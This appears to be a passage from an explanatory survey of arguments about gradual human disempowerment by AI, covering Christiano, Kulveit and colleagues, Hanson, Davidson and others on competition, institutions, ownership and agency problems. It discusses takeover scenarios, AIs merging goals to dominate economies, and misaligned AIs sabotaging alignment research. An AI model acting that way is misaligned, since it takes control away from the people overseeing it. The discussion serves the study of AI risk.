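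The researcher Carl Shulman warned in a comment on *What failure looks like* that readers might overlook the end of such a story, when AI systems with the wrong goals would control military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. A gradual loss of control may therefore end much as a takeover would.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In Christiano's story, AI systems pursue measures that no longer match what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI followed its instructions. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because these systems depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers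 can refuse an order. Even ideas need living people to spread them, so a movement that destroys its followers tends to disappear.

AI could weaken all of these ties by doing the work itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on governments to that of oil. A state funded by oil revenue needs little from its citizens and has less reason to listen to them, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies might be similar. Its automated police would fire if ordered to, even on a crowd that human officers might have joined. People could lose their influence without anyone wanting that to happen, if officials and managers keep choosing whatever works better.

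Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can simply move the problem. If AI takes people's jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but people would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes, which would shift leverage from them to the government.

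*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this could begin before AI works alone. People will probably first compete against teams of a person and an AI assistant. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they may still win the contracts, and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They depict a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given the history of technology. People act on what they believe is coming. If enough customers think that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off political movements and bans long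 before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but Jedlička predicts that the reaction itself could cause major conflict. By Kulveit and colleagues' account, resistance would also have to come early, because a strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers.

Delegating a decision is also different from losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules and take authority back. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Most people don't control a power station, but they can still decide whether their lights are on. The number of decisions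 AI makes is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have lost.

### Competition as an optimizer

A market can select strongly even if no company in it searches hard. Suppose 1,000 companies each try a strategy at random, and the others then copy the most profitable one. This selects one strategy in 1,000, which is about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, and later rounds can build on the result. Nobody can switch this selection off, because no single machine does it.

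Competition can also stop different errors from cancelling out. The agents in the three-goods example spend everything on goods. If they had to compete for resources, an agent that spent less on goods and more on growth would gradually gain resources relative to the others. Over time, the remaining agents would behave alike whatever they originally valued, and all of them would neglect anything that did not help them grow. Kulveit and colleagues quote a description of the same pressure on states, which competition forces to adopt whatever is effective.

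How quickly this happens depends on how much caution slows growth. In a hypothetical economy, careful companies own 99% and grow by 10% a year, while careless ones own 1% and grow by 15%. The careless ones catch up after about 103 years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. If AI speeds up growth so that careful companies double in size each year and careless ones grow to two and a half times their size, catching up takes about 21 years. A rule that removed the careless companies' advantage would stop the process if it applied to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would not, because a country that gave up the economic benefits might end up surrounded by more powerful countries that had kept them.

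The covariance formula from the models of limited optimization helps explain what Kulveit and colleagues add. Optimizing a proxy helps as long as higher-scoring options also tend to be better for people. Profit is a tolerable proxy today because customers mostly pay for things they want and workers can leave a bad employer. If companies come to sell mainly to other companies' AIs and employ hardly anyone, the covariance between profit and human welfare could fall to zero or become negative. Competition might then start to do harm even if optimization were no stronger than it is today.

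Competition among AI systems can produce strong optimization without giving any of them the reach to pursue its proxy to the extreme, so the result may be less bad than a single maximizer's. Donald Hobson, commenting on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), thought that most easily measured goals, if optimized hard enough, would end with a universe tiled with molecular smiley faces. In his example, an AI that enforces the law might begin with education and reducing lead pollution and end by rewiring human brains with nanotechnology, with no sharp line along the way. But getting that far requires enormous reach, and a police force that has to answer to courts and share a budget with hospitals would be stopped long before then.

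That limit lasts only while the competitors remain separate. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on *What failure looks like*, noted that AIs could merge their goals or become copies of one another, and so avoid many of the problems that keep human organizations small. Even if some countries forbade AI-run companies to merge, others might allow mergers to gain an advantage, until one AI ran an entire national economy and could defeat everyone else. Christiano agreed that this could make the dangers worse but did not think his story depended on it.

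### Law, trade and ownership

Robin Hanson, an economist who once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people worry too much about what machines will want. Someone forced to move abroad would look for a country with work, cheap goods and little crime, and would hardly consider its inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose their robots the same way, because what robots want matters little if they get it mainly through trade that both sides accept.

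Hanson compares humanity in a future where robots far surpass people to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they depend on others to respect their property. He is hopeful if robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. People's "retirement income" would then buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

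This proposal has a great advantage over getting values exactly right, because people with incompatible values already live under shared laws. It also offers a way that Barnett's hope could come true. But somebody has to enforce the law. One reader, who asked Hanson about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips, insisted that the law must also prevent power from becoming centralized. Human retirees can vote, and the workers who respect their pensions expect to retire one day too. People living among AIs might lack these further protections. A law that AIs use among themselves could protect the AIs' property but not people's.

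Hanson raised a different objection to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He saw Christiano's story as an agency problem, the economists' term for relying on an agent with different interests. The agency rent is what this costs the person who hires the agent. If a landlord's manager secretly keeps $100 of the $1,000 collected from tenants each month, the agency rent is $100 and the landlord still gets $900. Hanson argued that Christiano's scenario implies extremely high agency rents, and that the economic literature is strong evidence against rents on that scale. Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. The child would not obviously do worse, on average, with more capable agents.

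Davidson and Alexis Carlier examined that literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that the models rarely consider agents more intelligent than the people who hire them, and that small changes in a model's assumptions can alter its results. They also thought agency rents were too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. So the literature offers little support for either side of the argument about very capable AI. The young monarch also has courts and rival nobles who might catch a dishonest minister, but Armstrong argues that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

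Davidson replies to Kulveit and colleagues that even if people stop earning wages, some may still own companies, land and shares, and AIs could invest this wealth for them. All income would go to human owners if AIs earned no wages. Even if AIs were paid, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also remain the main audience for culture, so creators would have a reason to please them. On this view, the likelier danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, which again raises the question of how far anyone can trust other people's values.

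Owners' safety would depend on whether their investments keep pace with the AI-run companies. Suppose the companies grow by 10% a year, but people's savings grow by only 9% because their AI advisers serve them slightly badly. After 76 years, people would be about 700 times richer, but their wealth relative to the companies' would have halved. If the price of land had risen in line with the companies' wealth, people could afford only half as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually struggle to afford necessities in this way, even in a booming economy. In this example it would take centuries, and a tax could make up the difference.

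Ownership can also become a formality. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy lost its power partly by force. Parliament beheaded one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way knowing this had happened. The history therefore fits a takeover at least as well as gradual disempowerment.

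Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could all lose control if their AIs were well aligned. These leaders would be few, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also points out that people could benefit from handing decisions to an AI that is more competent and better motivated than they are.

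He calls his notes very rough, though, and he found the strongest opposing argument he could construct more convincing than he had expected. In that argument, there are about 20 companies and several blocs of countries, and the people who gain most in the short run may be those who let their AIs pursue worthless projects on the side. These people then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that an AI's wish for paperclips is as good as any other wish, and they buy AIs that don't contradict them. The cautious minority keeps its money but owns a shrinking share of the economy.

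That scenario requires AIs to stay slightly misaligned for many years without getting better or much worse. Davidson doubts this is stable. Millions of AIs could spend those years working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so fairly well-aligned systems might help produce better ones until the problem was solved. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, and the danger would again be a takeover. But if the AIs neither helped nor sabotaged the work, the slight misalignment could persist.

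Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one possible remedy, AI delegates that argue faithfully for each person's interests. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* could not tell whether they expect most people never to get such delegates or to lose their influence even with them. If access is the obstacle, governments could provide a delegate to everyone, as they now provide schools. But if less faithful delegates win more business, people may have to accept a delegate that doesn't quite represent them in order to have one that succeeds.
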